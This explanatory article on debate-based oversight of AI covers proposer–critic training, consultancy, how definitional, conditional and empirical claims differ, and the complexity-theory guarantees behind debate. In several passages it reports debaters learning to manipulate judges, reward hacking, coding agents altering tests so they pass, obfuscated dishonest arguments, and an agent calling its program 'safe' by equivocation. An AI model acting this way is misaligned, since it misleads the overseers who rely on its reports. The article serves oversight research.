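# How AI debate handles definitional, conditional and empirical claims

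## What is debate-based oversight, and what are the three kinds of claim?

Debate is a proposed method for overseeing AI systems that know more than the people or programs checking their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and decides who won. Developers then use the verdict as a training reward. If the method works, models learn to give answers they can defend against an equally capable opponent.

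Debate-based oversight responds to a weakness in a common way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards outputs with high scores. This works only when people can tell a true answer from a false one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they cannot, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Using an AI model as the judge does not help by itself, because the model in training can learn which mistakes the judge makes and exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking.

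*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal from researchers at OpenAI, begins by sorting tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. For others, such as a robot's backflip, a person can only recognise a good performance. In still harder tasks, an answer can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken in a way the person would miss. The criticism therefore needs to be criticised in turn, and repeating this step produces a debate.

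### The debate game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each chooses an answer to defend. They may choose the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first felt sure. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bob's answer had already beaten her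 original one.

The judge in this example hears very little of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, objections and replies that is far too big to read, and the debate follows a single path down it. One path can be enough because each debater has a reason to pick the objection most likely to succeed. If Bob's best objection fails, his weaker ones would presumably have failed too. OpenAI's public announcement of the idea, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and described the dispute as narrowing until it reaches a claim simple enough to judge directly. In a branching debate, that last claim is the leaf claim.

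Debate relies on the assumption that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not others. They also use an analogy with complexity theory to suggest how hard a question a limited judge could decide.

Debate is a training method. Copies of one model debate each other many times, and the finished model then answers questions without an opponent. Since human judges are slow and expensive, a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and stand in for them. A single debate is weak evidence. Beth Barnes, who had studied debates between human players at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered.

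### A proposer and a critic

More recent experiments often have one model propose a solution and another criticise it, instead of having two models defend rival answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics this way. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share *r* of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

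Without Bob, the critic, the judge's votes became less reliable as training went on, while Alice's reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of about two percentage points is small. The judge's lasting reliability probably matters more, because on a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

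The finished product uses only Alice's first answer, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiment, they compare him to a defence attorney who makes the strongest available case whatever the facts. They also had to cap the length of his critiques, because without a cap he learned to win by manipulating the judge.

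Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, loosened the format further by letting the critic agree with the proposer. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where they described the work, objected that this is no longer adversarial debate, just a grader with extra structure. The objection seems fair as a point about the name, because the original argument for debate depends on the critic looking for flaws, and a critic who may agree has less reason to do so.

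### Consultancy

To test whether having an opponent helps, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or human expert argues for one answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training from human feedback. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The judge could question the consultant but could not read the short story that the question was about. Human judges reached 74% accuracy with a human consultant and 84% with two human debaters. There was no such difference when GPT-4 argued in place of the humans.

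In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, arguing about little-known scientific and technological developments. The share of human judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, there was no real change (51.3% to 48.8%). Weaker AI judges gave mixed results.

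Elasky and colleagues think assigned sides make consultancy look worse than it is, since half the time the consultant must defend an answer it would not have chosen. In their open consultancy, the model picks its own answer and argues for it. If debate beats assigned consultancy, that shows it protects a judge from an adviser who is deliberately wrong half the time. Debate has to beat open consultancy to show that a critic helps even when the adviser is trying to be right.

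### Three kinds of claim

The examples so far treat a debate as a dispute about whether some answer is true. But debaters' statements differ in what it would take to show that they are true. Suppose an AI agent writes a program that handles customer records and delivers it with a report containing these sentences.

| Sentence in the agent's report | Kind of claim | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
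| "Safe" means passing the 40 listed tests. | Definitional | An agreed use of words |
| If run without network access, the program would leak nothing. | Conditional | Reasoning under a supposition |
| The program passed 38 of the 40 tests. | Empirical | Observation |

A definitional claim is true because of how someone has stipulated a word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) uses the invented word "raimex" as an example. If "raimex" means a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, then raimexes are certain to be rational, and nobody needs to observe one to know this. Similarly, if "safe" means passing the 40 tests, then a program that passes all 40 is safe, whatever else is discovered about it.

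A stipulation differs from the claim that follows from it. Hitchcock's *Definition*, a practical guide to defining terms, describes a stipulation as a commitment by the speaker combined with a direction to the audience, so it can be wise or unwise but not true or false. If a debater stipulates that "safe" means passing 40 tests, an opponent can't refute this by saying that the word doesn't really mean that. The opponent can reasonably object that the definition is a poor choice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give a reason for this objection, which is that a coding agent may learn to pass tests by any means, for instance by altering them.

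Hitchcock adds that anyone who stipulates a definition assumes a right to do so. The parties to a contract can define "business day" for that contract. It is much less obvious that an agent under review may define "safe" for its own review, so in a debate it would be prudent to define the word in the question, before either side speaks.

A conditional claim has the form "if A, then B", where A is the antecedent and B the consequent. In *Counterfactuals*, Edgington (2008) defends the view that to judge such a claim is to judge the consequent while supposing the antecedent is true. The antecedent never has to come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals notes that "if Bob were to dance, Leland would dance" still makes sense after someone has said that Bob never danced. So pointing out that the program has always run with the network on does not rebut the agent's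 conditional claim.

To assess this conditional claim, a judge supposes that the network is off and checks each way data could leave the program. If every one of them needs a network connection, nothing leaks. The judge also needs empirical facts about the code, such as whether the program writes to a removable drive, and an agreed definition of "leak". A tester could also make the condition true by switching the network off, which would give the judge something to observe.

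An empirical claim depends on how the world is, and some observation counts for or against it. A judge can check the figure of 38 by reading the test log or having someone run the tests again, but this requires access to the evidence. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Likewise, debaters cannot usefully argue about the figure of 38 if the judge cannot see the log and has no reason to trust a debater's copy of it.

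Often an empirical claim can't be settled until a term is defined. Hitchcock's example is the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty, which its researchers set at a daily income of $1.25 in 2005 prices and later at $1.90 in 2011 prices. Nobody can count the people below the threshold until someone sets it. After that, the count is a matter of fact, and it changes only if people's incomes or the threshold change. Likewise, somebody must decide what counts as passing a test before anyone can find that the program passed 38.

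### Stipulating a meaning and reporting one

When the agent says "'safe' means passing the 40 listed tests", it might be describing how the company's engineers already use the word, rather than stipulating a meaning. It would then be making an empirical claim about the engineers, which could be wrong.

Hitchcock treats a reported definition as a hypothesis that has to explain how people speak. If the engineers refuse to call a program safe when it passes all 40 tests but stores passwords unencrypted, the reported definition is too broad. If they call some programs safe that failed a test, it is too narrow. Either finding would refute the agent's report of usage, but not a stipulation. The claim that a stipulation took place, for example that the client's contract defines "safe" by the 40 tests, is also true or false, and reading the contract settles it.

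Some definitions both report how a word is used and stipulate a meaning for it. A cancer-research working group that Hitchcock discusses, for example, defined "fruit" partly by following various countries' food guides and partly by setting a uniform meaning for its own volume. Philosophers call such a definition an explication when it keeps the word's central uses and stipulates the rest. A judge has to ask which part a debater is relying on. Lawyers make this easier by writing "in this contract" before a list of definitions, and an agent could similarly write "in this report".

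### One sentence, three claims

Now suppose that the agent's report opens with the summary "The program is safe", and that two debaters argue over whether this is correct.

The summary's claim that the program is safe is false by the report's own definition, which required 40 passes. The program passed 38, so one definition and one observation settle the definitional claim. The debater defending the summary replies that the two failed tests concern what the program sends over a network, and that the program would leak nothing without one. That may be true, and it may even be what the client most needs to know, but it supports the conditional claim and doesn't change the two failures. A client who never saw the definition will probably read the summary as an empirical claim, a prediction that the program will do no harm once it is in use. That prediction depends partly on whether the client's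 machines really have no network access, which neither the definition nor the reasoning about a disconnected program can establish.

So the judge may accept a sound argument for one claim and give a verdict on another. A debater who relies on the two senses of "safe" to make the argument seem valid is equivocating, but the same confusion can arise with no intent to mislead. The reward does not reveal the confusion, because in the scheme of Kenton and colleagues, six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75 whether all six rested on the test count or three of them rested on the missing network.

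Experimenters have had to limit how much debaters can change their positions. In a small test by Irving and colleagues, two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other trying to get any wrong digit accepted. The honest program won 74.4% of the games when the liar didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit, and 88.9% when it had to name one at the start. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning throughout, because they feared that models tuned to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up saying the same thing in different words. Their rule keeps the two positions distinct, but a debater could follow it and still never say which meaning of "safe" it meant.

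## Can the three kinds of claim be told apart?

In the dispute over "The program is safe", a judge who knew which kind of claim each debater was making would know what to ask for: the client's contract for a definitional claim, an argument about a disconnected machine for a conditional claim, or the test log for an empirical claim. Courts have sorted disputes in roughly this way for more than two thousand years, but philosophers have argued about whether questions of meaning can be cleanly separated from questions of fact.

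### Sorting disputes in rhetoric and in law

Greek and Roman teachers of rhetoric sorted court cases by the first point on which the two sides disagreed. They called this point the stasis, and historians usually credit the scheme to Hermagoras of Temnos, who taught in the second century BC. A defendant could deny the act. He could admit it but reject the prosecutor's name for it, or accept the name and argue that he had been right to do it. He could also object that the court had no authority to try him. In *De Inventione*, Cicero gives the case of a man who steals a sacred object from a private house. Both sides agree on what he took and from where, but disagree about whether this makes him a thief or a temple robber.

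Stasis theory classifies disputes rather than sentences. "This man is a temple robber" raises a question of fact if he denies entering the house, and a question of definition if he admits taking the object but denies that this was temple robbery. Likewise, a judge can't classify "The program is safe" as definitional, conditional or empirical without knowing what the other debater concedes.

The scheme only partly matches the three kinds of claim. It has no separate heading for conditional claims, and it has one for whether an act was right, a question of value that none of the three kinds covers. Two debaters could agree on every definition, supposition and observation about the program and still disagree about whether it is good enough to release.

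Modern courts divide questions into law and fact. In an American jury trial, the judge decides what "fraud" means in a statute, and the jury decides what the seller told the buyer. Appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves but mostly defer to the trial court on the facts.

Many questions are mixed, because answering them means deciding whether known facts meet a known legal standard. The US Supreme Court considered one in *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018). A man had bought a debt of more than $2 million for $5,000. His romantic partner, who sat on the selling company's board, had proposed the sale to him. The question was whether the two sides had dealt with each other as strangers would. The Court treated this as mostly factual, because answering it meant weighing the details of one sale, so it deferred to the bankruptcy judge. In effect, it asked who was better placed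 to answer. The designer of a debate could do the same, which is easier than deciding whether a question is about law or fact.

Even the meaning of a word can be a question of fact. In *Brutus v Cozens* (1973), about a protester who had interrupted a match at Wimbledon, the House of Lords held that the ordinary meaning of "insulting" was for the magistrates to decide, as people who knew how others use the word, and was not a question of law.

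### Carnap, Quine and truth by definition

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, and synthetic if its truth also depends on the world. "All bachelors are unmarried" is the standard example of an analytic sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, empiricists liked the idea of analytic truth because it seemed to explain how some truths could be necessary and how people could know them without observation.

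Rudolf Carnap, one of the leading logical empiricists, gave this idea its most ambitious defence. Empiricists hold that knowledge of the world comes from experience, but nobody checks arithmetic by experiment. Carnap answered that the truths of logic and mathematics follow from the rules of a language, and that people choose those rules. In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), he argued that anyone may adopt whatever rules they like, provided they state them clearly. He later separated questions asked within a set of rules, which reasoning or observation can answer, from the question of which rules to adopt. He thought that choice was practical and, like the agent's stipulation about "safe", could be useful or useless but not true or false.

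Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, called the belief in a sharp line between analytic and synthetic truths a dogma. Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" turns "All bachelors are unmarried" into "All unmarried men are unmarried", which is true by logic alone. The replacement is legitimate only if the two expressions are synonyms, so Quine asked what makes them synonyms. A dictionary can't settle this, because its editors are reporting a synonymy that they believe already exists. Another test is whether swapping the expressions ever turns a truth into a falsehood, but "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" could pass it, since they may apply to exactly the same animals yet differ in meaning. The test works better in a language that contains the word "necessarily", since it is not necessary that creatures with hearts have kidneys. But Quine thought that one could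 understand "necessarily", in the sense required, only by already understanding "analytic", which makes the explanation circular.

Quine's other argument concerns evidence. When a prediction fails, scientists can give up the theory, an assumption about the instruments or, in an extreme case, a principle of logic. Quine concluded that observations test beliefs together, and that no separate class of sentences is immune to revision. Sacramento State's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism by W.V. Quine* emphasises that he thought nobody had explained what the line between definitional and empirical claims was, not just that it is hard to apply in practice.

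H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that people who learn the distinction from a few examples go on to sort new examples in much the same way, which would be odd if there were no distinction. They compared two remarks about a neighbour's three-year-old. If someone says the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, we don't believe it, but we know what would change our minds. If someone says the child is an adult, we don't know what to look for, and we suspect that the speaker is using a word in an unusual way. They also argued that giving up a sentence because it turned out to be false differs from giving it up because its words have changed meaning.

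This reply seems to be a strong defence of ordinary practice, but it doesn't supply the definition Quine asked for, and people can agree about the clear cases even if a great many others are unclear.

### What a debate needs from the distinction

A debate can manage with much less than Carnap wanted, because even Quine made an exception for stipulation. He accepted that a new expression introduced purely as an abbreviation means the same as the longer expression because someone has given it that meaning. In a later essay, *Carnap and Logical Truth*, he added that such a convention is an event, a decision someone makes at a particular moment. It gives the sentence no lasting special status, so people may later revise the sentence like any other.

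An event is enough for a debate, which is short. The protocol needs a record that, until the verdict, both sides will use "safe" for passing the 40 listed tests. The judge can then turn down any observation offered as a refutation of the definition. It doesn't have to be true by virtue of meaning in any deeper sense, and after the verdict anyone may abandon it. (Whether judges actually keep to such a definition is an empirical question.)

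The three kinds of claim are hard to tell apart when they depend on words whose meaning nobody has stipulated. Suppose that one of the program's two failures happened because the test machine ran out of disk space. One debater says the program passed 39 tests, since this failure had nothing to do with the program. The other says it still counts as a failed test. They agree about what happened on the machine, but the definition of "safe" uses the word "pass" without defining it. The judge could change the count or refine the definition, and can't tell from the log which to do. A longer definition would deal with full disks, but its additional words could cause the same problem. So the protocol should allow for requests for rulings on words in the middle of a debate, and a judge should answer them before counting anything.

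### Two tests of a stipulation

A stipulation should settle how to use a word without adding information about anything else. Logicians have two precise tests for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Both start with an existing language, *L*, and whatever the parties already accept. In the example, *L* might contain words for programs, tests and leaks. Adding the new word and its definition gives an expanded language, *L*⁺.

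Eliminability requires that people can always do without the new word. For every sentence *A* of *L*⁺, there must be a sentence *B* of *L* that the definition lets us prove equivalent to *A*. With the agent's definition, "The program is safe" becomes "The program passes all 40 tests". If the agent had written only that any program passing all 40 tests is safe, it would have left open whether to call a program safe if it passes only 38. Nobody could then eliminate "safe" from the sentence in dispute, and the debaters could argue about it indefinitely.

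Conservativeness requires that any sentence of the old language *L* that is provable in the expanded language *L*⁺ already be provable in *L*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a mere stipulation should not let anyone establish new things about, for example, the moon.

Suppose an agent writes, "A program is safe if it passes the 40 tests, and a safe program never leaks customer records." This "definition" fails this section's test. A new program could pass all 40 tests and still leak records if none of them looks for leaks, even though the sentence reads like a single definition.

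1. The new program passes the 40 tests, according to the log.
2. It is therefore safe, by the first half of the definition.
3. It therefore never leaks customer records, by the second half.

The conclusion, which doesn't contain the word "safe", is an empirical claim in the old vocabulary, and nothing in the log supports it. The agent has in effect asserted that programs that pass these tests never leak. An opponent could refute this by producing one program that passes the tests and leaks.

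Defining a name can also introduce an unproven factual claim in a less obvious way. A debater might say, "Let Culprit be the module that caused both test failures." If ψ(*x*) means "*x* is a module that caused both failures", the definition is that, for any *x*, Culprit = *x* if and only if ψ(*x*). This must hold when *x* is Culprit. Since "Culprit = Culprit" is true by logic, ψ(Culprit) must also be true, so some module caused both failures. But two unrelated modules may have caused one failure each, and the debater has ruled this out without looking at the code. For this reason, anyone who defines a name in classical logic must first prove that exactly one thing fits the description. The debater could avoid the problem by defining the predicate "is a culprit" instead, because a predicate can be true of no module.

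Whether a definition passes the two tests depends on the starting language. If both debaters had already accepted an audit showing that programs which pass the 40 tests never leak, the two-part definition of "safe" would let them prove nothing new. A judge therefore needs a list of what the parties have accepted before deciding whether a definition adds to it. Ordinary English has no exact rules of proof, so the judge must apply the tests informally, for instance by replacing the word with its definition throughout the argument. "A safe program never leaks" then becomes "A program that passes the 40 tests never leaks", which plainly needs evidence.

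However, substituting a definition for a term can go wrong inside a conditional claim. Suppose the debaters agree to use "Release A" for whichever version the client's server was running on Monday. Given that there was one such version, they know without further checking that it was Release A. But the client could have installed something else, so a claim can be true by stipulation without being true in every situation a debater might suppose. Saul Kripke, whose example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the name "Jack the Ripper", argued that the description in such a case only picks out what the name refers to and does not give its meaning. So "If the client had installed an older version, Release A would not have been running on Monday" makes sense, but with the description in place of the name, the sentence seems to say that the version running on Monday would not have been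 running on Monday.

### Banning the disputed word

The two tests apply when somebody has offered a definition, but debaters often contradict each other without offering one. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word in these cases and seeing whether any disagreement remains.

Chalmers opens with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means.

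His method is to ban the suspect word, then look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If there is one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. Otherwise, it was probably verbal. The new sentence counts as part of the original dispute only if reasonable parties who came to agree on whether it is true would then agree about the original sentence too. That agreement must not come merely from settling what the banned word means.

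Suppose the judge bans the word "safe". The debater defending the agent's summary can still say that the program would leak nothing without a network, and the critic that it passed 38 of 40 tests. If each accepts the other's claim, they don't disagree about the program. But if the critic adds that the program will send customer records to an outside server when run on the client's machines, which are online, and the first debater denies it, their disagreement is empirical and a tester could settle it. If they then dispute whether copying records to an unencrypted file on the same machine is a "leak", the judge can repeat the procedure with that word.

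Chalmers also suggests replacing one disputed word with numbered ones. For example, "safe₁" could mean passing all 40 tests, and "safe₂" could mean leaking nothing when disconnected. Both debaters can then agree that the program is safe₂ but not safe₁. One may still insist on asking which of these is real safety. Chalmers replies that people can study how a community uses the word, but that nothing else about the program depends on the answer.

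The choice of word can matter even when both sides agree on the facts. A contract may require payment for a "safe" program, just as a statute attaches a penalty to "murder". Chalmers imagines a prize paid only if the man goes round the squirrel. Debate is similar because the reward depends on the verdict on one particular sentence, so two debaters who agree about everything the program does still have a reason to argue over whether to call it "safe". A designer could remove that reason by having the judge vote separately on "safe₁" and "safe₂".

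Chalmers offers the method as a heuristic, and it relies on people already being able to recognise clear cases of verbal disputes. It can also fail when a language has too few words. If "good" were a language's only moral term, banning it would leave two people unable to state a real moral disagreement. What makes a dispute merely verbal is also unsettled. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, found problems with the existing accounts and proposed another.

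The assumption that the parties are reasonable is probably a bigger difficulty for AI debate. A debater who is losing on the facts has a reason to say that the dispute is only about words, and one who is losing on definitions can invent a factual disagreement. The judge should run the test rather than accept either debater's report of the result.

The test could still be useful to someone persuaded by Quine, because it starts from what happens to a dispute when people change their vocabulary and doesn't require a prior list of analytic sentences. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers hopes to rebuild a version of the analytic–synthetic distinction from disputes of this kind, though he calls that part of his work speculative. Carnap held that many of philosophy's central disputes are verbal, but Chalmers thinks more of them are substantive.

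### How well do language models sort disagreements?

Banning a word helps only after someone has noticed a dispute. When people agree on a sentence but mean different things by it, nobody thinks to run the test. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in working meetings. In its example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version written in the language Lua, but the engineer prepares with the modern PyTorch.

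Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write conversations between two people whose hidden assumptions differed, and tested models on 300 of them. One model read the transcript and wrote multiple-choice questions for the participants, and another model played the participants. A question exposed a hidden disagreement if the two participants gave different answers and the difference was genuine and new. Liu and colleagues also ran the procedure on 18 real meetings with 43 people, who confirmed 116 such findings. The researchers sorted the disagreements into six types, leaving a few as "other". In this table, recall is the share of planted disagreements of each type that GPT-5.4 found.

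| Type | What the participants differ on | Share, written dialogues | Share, real meetings | GPT-5.4's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term means | 24.2% | 18.1% | 61.5% |
| Referential | Which particular thing they have in mind | 15.8% | 2.6% | 35.8% |
| Criterial | What standard shows that a goal has been met | 23.3% | 31.9% | 67.1% |
| Scopal | What a task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% | 61.0% |
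| Presuppositional | What everyone already knows or has decided | 4.8% | 7.8% | 51.7% |
| Procedural | How to carry out the plan | 13.3% | 20.7% | 58.8% |

The 24.2% figure is weak evidence of how common definitional disagreements are. The instructions required at least one definitional disagreement in every written dialogue, and the 60 dialogues that human annotators checked contained 240 planted disagreements, or four each. The instructions alone could therefore account for the whole share, since one in four is 25%. The 18.1% from real meetings is more informative, although it covers only disagreements that the models found.

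The share of definitional cases also depends on what counts as definitional. If two people agree that a program must be safe but have different tests in mind, Liu and colleagues would call their disagreement criterial. A judge settling "The program is safe" would still need a definition. Counting criterial cases as definitional brings the share in real meetings to 50%.

Definitional disagreements were not especially hard to find. GPT-5.4 found them more often than most other types. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task found 49.1% of them and 65.4% of criterial disagreements. Every model did worst on referential disagreements. These figures measure whether a model exposes a disagreement of a given type, not whether it can name the type.

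GPT-5.4 scored 49.5% overall on a measure combining recall with the share of its questions that were useful. That was the best result for a model without special training. It scored 32.2% when it just listed the hidden disagreements, and 84.4% when it asked questions after seeing the participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts. Stronger models now exist, but they would lack the same information if they saw only a transcript. A debate judge could get some of it by questioning each debater separately, though the participants in this study had no reason to mislead anyone.

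Picking out the ambiguous words first and then asking about them can lower a model's score. When GPT-5.4 first chose the four expressions most open to several readings, its score fell to 9.7%. It often chose relevant words but then wrote answer options so general that both participants' meanings fitted the same one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell much less, from 43.0% to 39.9%. So a glossary at the start of a debate may not help much if its definitions are too broad to separate the readings that matter.

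In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to label disagreements about the risks of AI. They broke arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and compared optimists with pessimists. Their labels were current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Facts and forecasts are both empirical claims. Causal claims are harder to place because many are conditional in form, such as the claim that if some AI systems go rogue, good ones can stop them.

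A root disagreement is one that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. In the debate over whether AI threatens human survival, 40.1% of root disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values, which leaves about 4% for definitions. Definitions had almost no share in the debate about jobs. They seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship, but the sample was small and the difference from the expected share was not statistically significant.

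Definitions may cause more trouble than these shares suggest, because speakers often leave them out. Koçak and colleagues found that 39.7% of the definitional premises were implicit, compared with about 9% of the factual ones. The models had to infer the missing premises from the rest of the argument, as a judge would.

It isn't clear how accurate the labels are. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked separately, and a third made the final decision. DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict in roughly seven cases out of ten, and when they did, they gave it the same type 83% to 87% of the time. Two doctoral students checked whether the models had reported the speakers' reasoning faithfully and completely, and accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. Koçak and colleagues report no comparable check by people of the types given to disagreements. At least one label on a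 premise looks wrong. Roman Yampolskiy claimed that controlling superintelligence permanently is analogous to building a "perpetual safety machine", and the models marked this claim as definitional. But it is an analogy, and whether it holds depends on what such systems could do.

A protocol might instead ask debaters to announce at the start what their dispute will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, give a reason to doubt this would work. They asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree about, then compared the predictions with the disagreements in many separate forecasts. For 59 basketball games, the predicting model had read all the scouting reports that the forecasts used, yet its predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random reshuffling of the same questions did. The models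 in that test were fairly small, and they were predicting their own disagreements rather than an opponent's objections. Even so, a judge would probably learn more about what a dispute depends on by comparing several finished arguments than by asking for a list beforehand.

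## Which claims do the theoretical guarantees cover?

Theorists have proved that debate can let a judge decide questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. In their theorems, the judge can answer certain small questions, and two debaters use those answers to settle a large one. The theorems are not stated in terms of definitional, conditional or empirical claims, so whether a guarantee covers a claim depends on whether the debaters reach it by reasoning or the judge supplies it.

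### From one answer to a long debate

In the earliest result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that takes a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. *H* must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

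On its own, *H* can decide only questions that are easy to compute. If an AI system offers it a solution *x*, it can also decide questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes. A critic extends its reach again. Alice now has to find a statement *x* that the judge will accept whatever reply *y* Bob makes. In symbols, where *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", she can win if

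∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

A longer debate gives a longer formula, ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. By a textbook theorem, formulas like this can express every problem in PSPACE if the number of turns may grow polynomially with *n*. The result about debate follows because the designer can use the *H* from the formula as the judge, and Alice can then beat every reply exactly when the answer is yes.

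### Halving a long computation

A short debate can replace a long computation. For example, suppose a computation starts with 2 and, at each step, squares the number and keeps the last two digits. After eight steps the result is 36, but Alice claims it is 56. The judge has time to check only one step, so Alice has to state the number at the midpoint, Bob chooses the half he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left for the judge to check.

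| Steps in dispute | Alice's claim | Midpoint she names | Half Bob chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 2 becomes 56 | 36 at step 4 | 4 to 8 |
| 4 to 8 | 36 becomes 56 | 16 at step 6 | 6 to 8 |
| 6 to 8 | 16 becomes 56 | 56 at step 7 | 7 to 8 |
| 7 to 8 | 56 becomes 56 | None | The judge checks this step |

The judge squares 56, gets 3,136 and sees that the next number is 36, so Alice loses. Naming a different midpoint wouldn't have helped her. She could have said 16 at step 7, which leads to 56 because 16² is 256, but then her claim about the previous step, that 16 becomes 16, would be false. If both halves of a claim were true, the whole would be true, so a false claim always has a false half for Bob to choose. If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the true number every time, and the last step will be correct whichever halves Bob picks.

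Reducing eight steps to one takes three halvings, and reducing a million to one takes about twenty. A computer with *S* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*S* states, so it either stops within 2^*S* steps or repeats itself forever. If it stops, *S* halvings are enough to reduce its steps to one. This is why the theorem limits the computer's memory and not its running time.

The method also works for totals. Irving and colleagues use it to count the prime numbers in a huge range, and the judge has to test only one number at the end. In the dispute about the agent's program, Alice might say that it passed 19 of the first 20 tests and 19 of the other 20. If the true total isn't 38, at least one of those figures is wrong. After at most six choices, the judge needs to check only one entry in the test log.

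The conditions are demanding, however. Each step has to be deterministic, because in a simulation with random noise Alice could pick noise that looks plausible at every step but leads to a very improbable result. The judge also has to be able to read each midpoint. If a midpoint is too big to describe exactly, a debater can exploit the vagueness. This is one reason for cross-examination, which in theory also extends debate to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. Finally, the debaters have to play perfectly, and real ones don't. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often make an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only".

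### The judge's answers as an oracle

Nobody can write an algorithm that decides whether a clause in a contract is fair. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider an AI system that drafts long contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and people have to judge whether each passage is right. They model human judgment as an oracle, *O*, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The 2018 theorem treated the judge as an algorithm instead. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also describes this difference.

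The model also contains a set of instructions, *M*, which might be a procedure for reviewing the whole contract by asking *O* about every passage. The correct answer to a question is defined as whatever *M* would output if somebody carried it out in full, with *O* answering. That would take far too long, so Alice and Bob argue about what the output would be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the judge then needs to ask *O* only a fixed number of questions, however long the contract is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a related result for everything that debate can decide, with the number of checks growing only in proportion to log *n*.

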